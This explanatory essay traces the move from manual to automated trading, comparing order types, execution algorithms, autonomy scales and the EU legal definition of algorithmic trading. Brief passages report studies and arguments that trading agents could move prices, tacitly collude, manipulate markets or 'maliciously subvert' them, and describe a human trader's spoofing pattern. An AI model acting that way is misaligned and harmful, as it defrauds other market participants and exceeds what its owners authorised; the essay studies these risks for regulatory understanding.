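# From manual to automated trading, and how far people keep control of trading agents

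## The decisions that make up a trade

Automated trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets with software making at least some of the decisions. In manual trading, a person makes all of them. Each trade involves a series of decisions, from why to invest at all to what price to set on one small order. An investor can make any of these decisions personally or leave it to a program, so there is often more than one answer to who made a given trade.

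### From a wish to a settled purchase

Suppose a woman's goal is to have more money in retirement than a savings account will give her. She chooses a portfolio, the mix of assets she will hold, of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. Then she picks an asset, shares in a company called XYZ. Accounts of trading often skip these decisions because no order has reached a market yet, but they belong here because investors can hand them to software too.

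To buy the shares, she needs to place an order, which means deciding whether to trade at all, what to trade, when, how much, at what price, and how to manage the order after sending it. These are the order parameters. If no seller is matched with the order immediately, it stays in the market, and a person or program has to decide whether to leave it there, change its price or cancel it.

Private investors reach the market through a broker, a firm that trades on its customers' behalf. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Report on Meme Stocks* (2021) describes what happens next in the United States. The broker sends the order to a venue, which may be a stock exchange, an alternative trading system (a trading platform outside the exchanges) or a market maker (a dealer that buys and sells on its own account). Choosing the venue is therefore also part of the trade, but the customer seldom makes that decision.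 Once the venue has matched the order with a seller's, the customer receives a confirmation, a central processor publishes the price and volume, and a clearing broker verifies the details. Finally, at settlement, the buyer receives the shares and the seller receives the money.

MacKie-Mason and Wellman (2006), in *Automated Markets and Trading Agents*, compress all this into three stages. "Connecting" means searching for an opportunity to trade, "dealing" means negotiating the terms, and "exchanging" means carrying out what the parties agreed. In the XYZ purchase, finding a venue is connecting, the order and its match are dealing, and clearing and settlement are exchanging. They also call the last stage "execution", a confusing choice because traders use that word for the match itself. Their scheme starts with the search for a trade, so the investor's goal and portfolio come before it. They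 concede that the boundaries blur and that the steps can repeat or overlap. People rarely automate all three stages. A market may have software on one side of a deal and a person on the other, and the software may do only part of its owner's job. MacKie-Mason and Wellman conclude that there is little use in treating the automation of a whole market as a single problem, and they discuss the components one at a time.

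### The order book

For each share an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that have not yet traded, sorted by price. Suppose the book for XYZ looks like this when the investor's order arrives:

| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $20.05 | | 500 |
| $20.03 | | 300 |
| $20.02 | | 200 |
| $20.00 | 400 | |
| $19.99 | 600 | |

The highest price any buyer offers, $20.00, is the bid. The lowest price any seller will take, $20.02, is the ask, and the two cents between them are the spread. A trade happens only when a buyer accepts the ask or a seller accepts the bid. Economists call this a continuous double auction. It is "double" because both buyers and sellers submit offers, and "continuous" because, as MacKie-Mason and Wellman explain, a trade happens as soon as two compatible offers are present.

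A market order is an order to trade at the best price available. If the investor sends one for 400 shares, she gets 200 at $20.02 and 200 at $20.03, and pays $8,010. She is almost certain to get the shares, but she can't be sure of the price. A limit order sets the worst price she will accept. With a limit of $20.02, she gets the first 200 shares, and the order for the other 200 stays in the book, where it is now the best bid. With a limit of $20.00, she gets nothing at first and joins the queue behind the 400 shares already there. If a seller later accepts $20.00, she saves at least two cents a share compared with the market order, but if the price rises and doesn't come back, she buys nothing.

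Investors can also specify how long an order stays open. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, describes the common instructions in *Understanding Order Types*, an investor bulletin updated in August 2026. An order generally expires at the end of the trading day unless the investor chooses otherwise. A "good-til-canceled" order stays open longer, while an "immediate-or-cancel" order is filled as far as possible immediately and the rest is canceled.

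A stop order becomes a market order when the share reaches a price that the investor has chosen. In a trailing stop, that trigger price moves. In the bulletin's example, an investor buys XYZ at $20, sees it reach $22, and places a trailing stop to sell at one dollar below the market price. The share rises to $24, and the trigger rises to $23. When the share price falls, the trigger stays at $23 and sets off the sale there, though the investor may get a different price. The investor chose one number, the one-dollar gap, and a calculation set the stop price and the moment of sale while she was free to do something else. This is about the least that an investor can delegate in trading, and brokers offer it to ordinary customers.

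### Large orders and their children

Unlike the private investor's order, a pension fund's market order for 200,000 shares of XYZ would use up the 1,000 shares offered in the book above and keep pushing the price up. The usual solution is an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones and sends them to the market over time (SEC staff, 2014). Traders call the whole order the parent order and the small ones child orders.

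In *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, Beason and Wahal (2020) follow such an order through an investment firm. It usually starts with a portfolio manager, who enters it into an order management system. That system checks it against the firm's own rules and the regulator's, and may merge it with other managers' orders for the same share. If one of the firm's funds is selling what another is buying, the firm may match the two internally and send only the remainder to market. An execution system then passes the order to a broker, whose algorithm takes over "in a mostly automated fashion". The shares return by the same path, and the order management system divides them among the funds by rules the firm set beforehand.

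How an algorithm handles a parent order is normally a trade secret, but Beason and Wahal obtained one large broker's records for 2012 to 2016, covering four standard algorithms and 961 client institutions. The average parent order was for $287,000 of shares over 84 minutes. The 2.3 million parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, or roughly 130 each. Fewer than 0.4 percent of the child orders were market orders, compared with more than half of retail investors' orders in earlier studies. Most child orders were limit orders, and nearly all the rest were "pegged" orders, whose price moves automatically with the best prices in the market.

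These small choices cost money. An aggressive child order, which a program prices to trade at once, moved the quoted price by 2.03 basis points (hundredths of a percent) within ten seconds. Even a passive one, which waits and may never trade, moved it by 0.84. Beason and Wahal also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of aggressive child orders within a parent order went with expected costs 10 to 23 percent higher, after they controlled for market conditions and the particular stock.

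The client had chosen the share, the quantity, the algorithm and the start and end times, and could add a worst acceptable price and a cap on its percentage of the trading volume. Software set the price of each child order. Clients with the right systems could watch the child orders go out, but with about 130 in 84 minutes, probably few clients judged each price. The records come from a single broker and are now a decade old. Beason and Wahal argue that standard algorithms are built much alike from one broker to the next, so the general pattern is more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact percentages.

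### Floor, screen and software

For most of the history of stock exchanges, a broker on a trading floor called out a price, and another broker called back to accept it. People set every parameter of the trade, relayed the offers and replies, and managed the order. Angel, Harris and Spatt (2010) write in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* that large investors used floor brokers to hide the size of their orders, because a good broker revealed it only to traders who wouldn't exploit it.

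When a trader types an order into a screen, one computer carries the message and another finds the match, but the trader has chosen the share, the quantity and the price. This is computer-mediated trading, and the decisions are still manual. A trading agent is software that sets at least one order parameter on behalf of a person or firm, such as the price of a child order or the choice of what to buy. EU law has a separate category, algorithmic trading, which depends on how far a computer algorithm determines the parameters without human intervention. MacKie-Mason and Wellman use "trading agent" differently, to mean the person and the computer together.

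A market may be unable to tell whether a person typed an order or a program generated it. MacKie-Mason and Wellman give the example of eBay, which could not necessarily distinguish a bid someone entered in a browser from one a program posted in the same format seconds before the auction closed.

The move from the trading floor to software took about a generation. Mahoney and Rauterberg write in *The Regulation of Trading Markets* that automated matching has mostly replaced deals struck face to face or by telephone, and that trading once concentrated on a share's home exchange is now spread across many automated venues. Angel and colleagues measured the steepest part of the change. The New York Stock Exchange handled 80 percent of the volume in its own listed shares in January 2003 and 25.8 percent in December 2009, a drop that mostly reflects competition between venues. Two other figures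 are better evidence of how people traded. The average trade on the exchange fell to about 300 shares by the end of 2009, half of what it had been five years earlier, as computers made it easy to split orders into small pieces. On Nasdaq, the rival electronic market, traders cancelled fewer than 10 orders for each one that traded at the start of 2002, and later more than 30. Knight Capital, itself an electronic trading firm, commissioned the paper and supplied some of the data, so the paper's conclusion that investors were the main winners calls for more caution than its counts do.

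The New York Stock Exchange still has a trading floor, but trading went on without it for two months in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020), the exchange's owner announced in March that it would close the floor after several people there tested positive for COVID-19, and reopened it on May 26.

### Direct and indirect instructions

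Trading is more automated when a person's instructions leave more decisions to the software. MacKie-Mason and Wellman distinguish direct instructions from indirect ones. "Buy 100 shares XYZ at $20" is direct because it specifies the trade, so the computer only has to deliver the order. "Balance my portfolio" is indirect. It specifies the result the investor wants and leaves the software to work out which shares to buy and sell, how many, and when. MacKie-Mason and Wellman also count trading as partly automated when software summarises market data or recommends a trade, even if a person then types the order.

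Program trading was an early large-scale case. In index arbitrage, one of its main forms, a program compares the price of a stock-index future (a contract on the value of a whole index) with the price of the shares in that index, and trades when the gap exceeds a threshold. People choose the strategy and the threshold, and the program determines whether and when to trade. The New York Stock Exchange defined program trading as any trade in fifteen or more stocks worth at least a million dollars in total. By that definition, it made up 51.2 percent of volume in the last week of January 2005. This is a poor measure of automation, because it would include a basket of shares that a person had picked by hand and exclude a program that traded a single stock all day.

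Instructions can be even less direct. Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan argued in 2017 that increasingly competent trading agents will be capable of initiative at wider levels, so law and ethics will need clearer boundaries and regulators will need better ways to enforce them. A talk the year before, *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016), outlined what these levels might look like. Its example is an agent with one indirect instruction, to profit from arbitrage, which means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. At the lowest level, the agent only searches for existing price gaps. At the next level, it moves prices to widen the gaps. Beyond that, it creates new gaps, for instance by inventing financial instruments, and at the highest level it maliciously subverts the market.

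The level at which an agent moves prices is the easiest to picture, because human traders have already worked there. Wellman shows a UK regulator's record of a trader named Coscia, who placed an order to buy 17 lots at 115.86 and then, within a quarter of a second, three larger orders to sell at slightly higher prices. These made sellers seem plentiful, and his buy order filled. He cancelled all three sell orders within about 30 milliseconds, ran the pattern in reverse, and sold his 17 lots at 115.88. The whole sequence took 0.609 seconds. US law calls this spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. The offence therefore lies in how the trader manages the order after sending it, a parameter that is easily forgotten.

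Coscia intended his trading pattern, but if an agent instructed only to make money arrived at the same pattern by itself, it would be much less clear who intended what. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge raise this difficulty in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, their editorial introducing Wellman and Rajan's paper. They write that the autonomy of such a system makes its behaviour hard to predict and hard to class as intentional or not. Wellman's levels classify possible behaviour and are not evidence that agents have reached those levels.

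Trading agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, take over decisions nearer the top of the chain. *The Agentic ETF* (2026) defines agentic trading as delegating judgment as well as execution. The agent chooses what to trade and why, without a person approving each trade, and uses the execution algorithms described above as tools. Working systems can delegate much less. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes one in which people design the strategy and the risk rules, including a limit of five open positions at a time. The model sets the parameters of each trade within that strategy and those rules, and a separate engine sends the orders. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) predicts that most institutions will stay closer to this pattern or delegate even less, using agents that help to read signals and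 prepare orders but seldom start large trades themselves.

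## Why no sharp line separates human from machine trading

A person who types an order is trading by hand, and an agent that invests money with only the instruction to increase it is trading by machine. Many arrangements lie between these two, each only slightly different from the next.

### Seven small steps

An investor who wants 400 shares of XYZ types a market order, and it fills at once. She decided to trade and chose the stock, the quantity and the time. The offers in the order book determined the price, but the exchange's matching program applies the same rule to every order and makes no choices for her.

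Suppose she lives in a distant time zone, places a limit order at $20.00 instead, and goes to bed. While she sleeps, a seller accepts her price. This time she set the price but gave up control over when the trade happened.

Once she owns the shares, she places a stop order to sell if the price falls to $18. Her limit order sat in the market where anyone could accept it, but the stop order enters the market only if a program watching the price detects that it has fallen to $18. If she switches to a trailing stop, the program also calculates the trigger price, so she no longer knows it in advance.

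A fund manager who gives an execution algorithm a parent order for 200,000 shares lets it set the size, timing and price of every child order. A rebalancer, a program that keeps a portfolio at a chosen mix of assets, also chooses what to buy or sell. An agent that is given money and told to make more also picks the assets and the strategy, so the owner sets only the goal.

No single step in this sequence clearly turns human trading into machine trading. The stop order is the first step where software sends an order, but a line there would make machine traders of ordinary customers who use a standard safety feature. The rebalancer's owner stops naming trades, but the fund manager had already stopped naming most of his, since software produced the child orders. The last step, to the agent, looks the largest, but an owner can shrink it by adding rules one at a time (only large companies, no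 borrowing, never more than five percent in one share) until the agent has little more freedom than the rebalancer.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but after enough removals no heap is left.

Software developers have also treated orders and agents as a continuous series. In *Implementing an Agent Trade Server*, Boman and Sandin describe an experimental Swedish system that opened to selected developers in January 2003. Some investors always want more complicated orders than an exchange's software accepts, and Boman and Sandin proposed trading agents to place them. They cite a broker's stop-loss service as evidence that even amateurs were used to this type of instruction. An investor who couldn't program would fill in a simple questionnaire and receive a template agent. In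 one log, an agent called Daytrader registered a rise in the asking price from 100 to 101 and, ten milliseconds later, created an order for ten shares at 101. The server used delayed prices from the Stockholm exchange and a simulated order book, so it shows how such an agent could work but not how one would have performed in a live market.

Much of the difficulty comes from conditional instructions. When XYZ falls to $18 and the stop order sells, it is defensible to say that the investor chose the moment, because she set the condition, or that the program did, because it detected that the condition was met. The cases differ in how much of the trade the owner could have predicted when giving the instruction. With the stop order, the investor knew the share, the quantity and roughly the price. With the trailing stop, she knew less about the price. The rebalancer's owner could work out each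 trade only if he knew how prices were going to move, and the profit-seeking agent's owner probably couldn't work them out even then. Predictability declines gradually across these cases, which is why attempts to find a step that divides human from machine trading keep failing.

### Four ways to compare trading systems

Working systems are harder to rank than the seven steps, where each example hands over more than the one before. They differ in which order parameters they set, how much freedom the instruction leaves, how long they run unattended, and whether they can change their own rules. The table compares an execution algorithm like those in Beason and Wahal's records, a simple rebalancer, and the language-model traders in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*.

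| | Execution algorithm | Rebalancer | Language-model trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Size, time and price of child orders | Which asset to buy or sell, how much, when | Which asset, which direction, and the exit prices |
| Freedom | Some, within a fixed share, total and period | Almost none | Wide, within risk rules |
| Time unattended | 84 minutes on average | Possibly years | Months in operation, with some human intervention |
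| Changes its own rules | No | No | No, but it consults its past trades |

The ranking of these systems depends on how they are compared. The language-model trader ranks first for the decisions it takes, and the execution algorithm ranks last. The rebalancer ranks first for time unattended but last for freedom, because its targets and the current prices leave only one correct trade. The execution algorithm has more freedom because it can choose among many prices for each child order.

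The language-model trader is hard to place on the last two rows. People intervened during the months on record, though not always in a particular trade. From 13 to 25 August, during a move to new infrastructure, a setting disabled the engine that closes positions at a chosen loss or profit. As for its rules, the model has standing instructions to use a record of its earlier trades and their results, so its choices can change with experience, although Hygentra, which runs the system, does not retrain it as it trades.

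Another type of system would upset the ranking again. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) describes simulated traders that begin with an objective and no trading rules. The objective rewards profit after costs and risk, and penalises stress in the market. A learning procedure then finds a policy, meaning a rule that links market conditions to actions. The only thing the trader decides is how much exposure to hold, from a fixed set of levels. It would come near the bottom on the range of its decisions and at the top on forming its own rules. (Agents that go on revising their rules after deployment raise a further question about human review.)

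How long a program runs unattended isn't fixed. The same portfolio rebalancer can run for a year without intervention or wait each month for its owner's approval.

### What the general scales measure

Researchers outside finance have ranked levels of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who published a ten-level scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea equipment. In its best-known wording, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and one suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, decides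 whether to report at level 9, and ignores the person at level 10.

A trailing stop is at level 7 because it sells without asking the investor and the broker then confirms the sale. An agent that invests a whole fortune at its own discretion and reports every trade is also at level 7, because the scale measures who makes the final decision but not how much that decision covers.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with part of this problem in 2000. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) describes their model as an extension of the ten levels across four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. A program that scans the news and flags cheap shares for a person who types the orders would score high on the first two functions and low on the others. This is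 an improvement, but it still treats choosing an action as one function. An execution algorithm has complete control over the price of a child order and none over which company's shares to buy. Describing it properly would require a separate level for each order parameter.

Simpler schemes distinguish only two or three arrangements. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), a record of a forum, describes three for unmanned vehicles. Under direct control, the operator steers. Under management by consent, the system makes a decision and waits for approval. Under management by exception, the system begins to act and the operator can override it. All three can apply to trading, but their usefulness depends on its speed. At the average pace in Beason and Wahal's records, an owner who had to consent to every child order would need to approve one every 39 seconds.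 Under management by exception, an override can cancel an order that is still waiting but can't undo a completed trade. The owner can then only trade back at whatever price the market offers.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the most detailed recent scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. As an operator, an investor plans the trade and asks the agent for help, perhaps with a summary of XYZ's accounts. As a collaborator, she shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. As a consultant, she gives feedback while the agent leads, and she may have no way to take over. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs her consent for an important action. As an observer, she can only read the logs and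 switch the agent off.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while one that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. The trailing stop resembles the calculator agent because its owner can do little except watch or cancel it, so it would rank at the top of the scale, above a language-model trader that asks before each purchase. Feng and colleagues meant their levels for software that contains an AI model and might not rank a trailing stop at all, but the comparison still shows that the scale does not measure capability.

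The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels depends on the agent's capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes a chosen success rate. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. A more capable agent will usually need less, whatever its developer intended. Success would also be hard to define in trading, because profits over a short test depend heavily on luck. Feng and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the levels. They write that if an agent can earn money after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval, although the two have different levels.

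The same role name can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares these five roles with a scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. On the 2023 scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

The scales can still be useful. The TrustX framework cites the levels of driving automation, which show that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Each scale applies to one question about a particular decision, usually whether a person must act before the system does. A scale becomes misleading when a single number is used to describe a whole chain of trading decisions.

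### A difference that other traders cannot see

Other traders have even less information than a system's owner does. De Luca, Szostek, Cartlidge and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the UK government, write that on many electronic markets a trader never knows whether the other party to a trade is a human. These markets are anonymous by design. The exception is a market where a customer asks a dealer for a quote, because each side then knows who the other is.

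Anonymity makes it hard to measure how much trading is done by software. De Luca and colleagues put the "commonly-quoted" estimates of software's share of trades on the major European and US exchanges at 30 to 70 percent in their abstract, but at nearly 50 percent for Europe and nearer 75 percent for the United States in their introduction. Borch (2022), in *Stock markets are facing a major challenge*, cites estimates that fully automated algorithms account for 99 percent of order volume in some markets. That figure is not comparable with the older ones because it counts orders rather than trades, and programs cancel a large proportion of their orders. Goldstein (2026) says in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that there is still no available data on which participants rely on which algorithms.

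People may fail to spot a program even when they know it is there. In a 2003 negotiation experiment by Byde and colleagues, three human bidders knew they were competing with a software agent but could not identify it in interviews afterwards. Grossklags and Schmidt (2006) report that result in *Software Agents and Market (In)Efficiency*. In their own market experiment, they varied whether people knew about the software.

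The researchers ran 18 sessions in June 2002 with 108 students from the University of Jena, six to a session. In six sessions, only people traded. In another six, a software agent also traded, but the researchers didn't mention it to the students. In the last six, they wrote in the instructions that "an automated trader is participating" but didn't explain what it would do.

The students traded contracts in five imaginary companies for 75 minutes. The true values of the five contracts always added up to 100 units of experimental money, and a bank would buy or sell a complete set at that price. This let the agent profit without assessing any of the companies. When the lowest asking prices for the five contracts added up to less than 100, it bought them and sold the set to the bank. When the highest bids added up to more than 100, it bought a set from the bank and sold the contracts separately.

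In each of twelve rounds, one company's value changed and each student received a different private hint about the change. After four minutes of trading, Grossklags and Schmidt announced the true value, and trading continued for two more minutes. The average of the six hints was always correct, so pooling them would have given the right price. The researchers scored prices by their distance from the true value, with 1 as a perfect score. A contract worth 25 and trading at 20 scored 0.80.

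| Average per session | No agent | Agent, students not told | Agent, students told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price accuracy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| All trades | 141.7 | 108.2 | 119.2 |
| Trades between people | 141.7 | 91.2 | 92.5 |

The hidden agent made prices less accurate, which surprised the researchers, and announcing its presence removed almost all of that loss. In a regression on all the sessions, the agent lowered accuracy by 0.044, significant only at the 10 percent level, and the announcement raised it by 0.049, significant at the 5 percent level. The students kept trading when they knew about the software, and the total number of trades did not differ significantly between the conditions. However, trades between people fell significantly in the sessions with an agent.

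Grossklags and Schmidt attribute the lost accuracy to that fall, because only trades between people could combine the private hints, and the agent displaced some of those trades. They suggest that students who knew about the agent traded more cautiously and closer to true value. But they found no effect of the announcement on the trading behaviour they measured, so they inferred the caution from the prices. They also never announced an agent when none was present, because experimental economists don't lie to participants. The announcement might therefore have improved prices even without an agent.

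Six sessions per condition is a small sample, especially when one session with a hidden agent had 43 trades and another had 244. The students also had only ten euros each and faced a single, passive strategy. Still, the experiment suggests that the presence of software can affect a market even when nobody can tell which trades it made. It does not help locate a line between human and machine trading, because the students reacted to the words "automated trader" without knowing which decisions the program made.

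### Do systems that learn differ in kind?

A vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. Someone who types a market order is trading by hand, and the argument from small steps gives no reason to doubt it. A regulator can still choose a line for practical purposes, as the law does when it sets an age of adulthood.

Some writers believe a real break comes further along, between systems that follow written rules and systems that learn their own. Borch, a sociologist, divides trading algorithms into two generations. In the first, which took off at the start of this century, a trader works out a strategy and programmers turn it into "if... then" instructions. In the second, which firms began to adopt in the mid-2010s, a machine-learning system develops a strategy from market data. A report by the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, draws a similar contrast, using the example of AlphaGo,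 the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo learned from large numbers of games and had no hard-coded rules for choosing its moves.

Goldstein explains how this happens in Q-learning, a common method. The program's strategy is a table of expected payoffs for each action in each market state, and the program learns the entries without a person writing them. After each action, it adjusts the matching entry, giving some weight to the new result and some to past experience. It experiments often at first, and later mostly takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

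In simulations that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, several such programs traded on information about an asset. Without exchanging messages, they often ended up trading less aggressively than competitors would, and made more profit as a result. When the market had little random noise, they learned that aggressive trading would move the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others. When it had a lot, they abandoned aggressive strategies after a few poor results. Goldstein considers the findings credible for real markets because a program has no awareness of being in a laboratory. This avoids the problem that people may act differently when they know they are in an experiment, but the simulated market is still much simpler than a real one.

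The legal version of the argument is about intent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) argues that trading agents built with deep reinforcement learning, which combines this trial-and-error method with large neural networks, can manipulate a market or collude regardless of what any person intended. When a program follows written rules, an investigator can at least ask why someone wrote them. But Azzutti also recognizes intermediate cases. He sorts the ways AI trading may lead to manipulation into four scenarios with varying degrees of human involvement, from AI as a victim to misconduct by AI alone.

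The shift from written rules to learned ones also happens in small steps. A trader might write the rule "buy when the price is two percent below fair value" and let a statistical model estimate fair value. Next, the model might set the two percent, then choose between several written rules, then produce the rules. Borch acknowledges that people still design the learning system and choose and clean its data, and he calls the result "semi-autonomy". Language-model traders fit neither the rule-based generation nor the learning one, because learning produced the model but people wrote the strategy it follows. A study summarised on the Oxford Law Blogs found that algorithmic trading systems were still mostly a hybrid of human and machine.

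It is also unclear how much of the market this concerns. Borch writes that second-generation algorithms dominate, but the 99 percent estimate he cites covers all fully automated algorithms, including those with written rules. Goldstein's point about missing data also applies here.

The best evidence for a difference in kind concerns what people can find out about a system. Borch drew on 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading for *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*. He found that firms lack insight into how and why certain machine-learning systems produce their trading rules, and that the risks change most when market conditions shift dramatically. Systems with written rules can also fail badly, as when Knight Capital lost 460 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012 after its system unexpectedly activated some old algorithms.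 But an engineer can read the code after such a failure and find the instruction that caused the trades. Borch argues that even the developers of the most complex neural networks may be unable to explain a particular trade.

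## What the law counts as algorithmic trading, and who answers for it

Automation increases by degrees, but regulators need a threshold, and European Union law sets a low one. Trading counts as algorithmic as soon as software determines a single order parameter. The firm must then limit its orders, be able to cancel them all at once, and keep records, whether the software does simple arithmetic or runs a neural network. Regulators in the United States and India have tried other approaches, which avoid some of the difficulties of the European rule but create new ones.

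### The European test

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in financial instruments where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to start an order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that a firm uses only to choose a venue, to process orders without determining any trading parameter, to confirm orders, or to handle completed trades.

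The examples don't mention the choice of what to buy, but the list is open-ended and the detailed rules cover that choice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which lawyers call RTS 6, sets out the duties of firms that trade algorithmically. It covers both "investment decision algorithms", which determine what to buy or sell, and "order execution algorithms", which carry out a decision already made.

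Under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), a system operates with "limited human intervention" if it makes decisions according to pre-determined parameters at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. Trading is therefore still algorithmic if software chose the price, even if a trader chose the share, the quantity and the moment. The United Kingdom kept both this condition and the definition of algorithmic trading when it left the EU. The definition is in the UK regulator's glossary, under the FCA's *algorithmic trading*, and Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces the UK version of the condition.

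At some firms, an algorithm determines an order's parameters and a trader authorises the order before it goes to market. This still counts as algorithmic trading under the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators. According to the briefing, the trader's approval does not change the fact that an algorithm determined the parameters. On this reading, trading falls outside the definition only when a person determines every parameter.

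ESMA's reading seems the better one, although its briefing is non-binding and a firm could challenge it in court. The firm could argue that if any decision by software satisfies the human-intervention condition, the words "with limited or no human intervention" add almost nothing to the definition, and lawyers usually assume that legislators meant each phrase to have an effect. But the directive's next paragraph, on high-frequency trading, requires a system that acts "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". The legislators knew how to make the approval of individual orders count, and they did so there but not in the general definition.

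ESMA lists strategies driven by machine learning among its examples of algorithmic trading. This is sensible, since it would be odd if greater freedom took software outside the definition. Someone reading Article 18 literally might still argue that software trained by reinforcement learning falls outside it, because the software forms its own rules instead of following "pre-determined parameters".

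### Routers, alerts and rebalancers

A router is a program that decides where to send an order. If it sends an investor's whole order for 400 shares of XYZ to one exchange, it has chosen only the venue, and the trading is not algorithmic. A smart router might send 200 shares to one venue and 200 to another, then redirect whatever remains unfilled. ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022) counts this as algorithmic trading because the smart router splits the order, while a simple router leaves every part of it unchanged, including its size. Simple routers are exempt because the directive lists them among its exclusions, even though the choice of venue can affect what the investor pays.

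According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), the legal definition also excludes an algorithm that only tells a trader about an opportunity, provided the execution isn't algorithmic. The trader still sets every parameter of the order. MacKie-Mason and Wellman take a broader view, in which a program that recommends a trade has already automated part of it.

The exemption is hard to apply when the information is very specific. Suppose a program suggests buying 400 shares of XYZ at $20.00. If the trader clicks to approve a ready-made order, the trading is algorithmic under ESMA's position on approval. If she types the same order into a blank form, the program has arguably only informed her. ESMA does not explain how detailed a suggestion can be before it determines the order. This distinction matters a little less because RTS 6 exempts from its testing requirements any pure investment decision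 algorithm whose orders people execute by hand.

ESMA's list of activities that count as algorithmic trading when a firm automates them includes deciding to rebalance a portfolio or adjust exposures, whether by pre-defined rules or in response to market conditions. A program that compares a fund's holdings with its targets and calculates that the fund must sell 900 shares has determined whether to trade, what to trade, and how much. There is no exception for simple calculations. *Algorithmic trading*, a reference page on the EU emissions market, quotes a 2016 ESMA answer that an algorithm with only "a small number of processes" still counts.

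Four systems that might sit on the same trading desk come out of the test like this:

| System | What software determines | What a person does | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price alert | Nothing in the order | Types every parameter | No |
| Simple router | The venue | Sets everything else | No |
| Execution algorithm | Size, time and price of child orders | Chooses the share, total and period | Yes |
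| Rebalancer with approval | Whether to trade, what and how much | Accepts or rejects each order | Yes |

A manager who rejects half of the rebalancer's proposals probably has more control over her trades than one who starts an execution algorithm and leaves it unattended. The test classifies both the same way because it depends only on whether software determined a parameter.

A trailing stop probably counts as well, because the broker's software determines when to sell, and ESMA's examples include stop-loss triggers. The duties in RTS 6 fall on investment firms and members of trading venues, so here they fall on the private investor's broker, not on the investor herself.

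### A category that covers nearly everyone

The legal category of algorithmic trading is very wide in ordinary securities markets. ESMA writes that professional trading without computer algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", and that firms trading with their own money are most likely engaged in algorithmic trading. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's commentary, has reservations about the second conclusion. It also notes that other regimes may apply to products that aren't financial instruments, such as wholesale energy.

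The legal label "algorithmic trading" is so broad that it is less useful for identifying risky firms. It covers both a small asset manager that rebalances once a month and a firm that sends thousands of messages a second. Firms must also flag algorithmic orders in their records and their reports to regulators, but the flag is less informative when most professional orders carry it.

Much of RTS 6 supports the usual reply that the duties scale with the risk. Firms must fit their controls to the nature, scale and complexity of their business. Larger changes to a live system need deeper review beforehand. In the yearly stress test, a firm runs its systems at twice its highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, so a small manager tests at very low volumes. High-frequency traders have additional record-keeping duties.

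Other duties shrink much less for smaller firms. Every firm in the category needs a kill function. ESMA expects pre-trade controls on every order, whatever its size and however often the firm trades, although a firm can omit a type of control that is irrelevant to its business if it explains why. Each year the firm must also assess its compliance with RTS 6 article by article, and senior management must approve the report. A small manager will have less to write under each heading but must cover the same headings, so the reply is right about the depth of the work but less convincing about the number of tasks.

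RTS 6 also scales its testing requirements mainly by an algorithm's potential impact on fair and orderly trading. A rebalancer with the wrong targets could severely damage one client's retirement savings without moving any price. Most of the client's protection would then come from other rules, such as the general duty to act in clients' interests.

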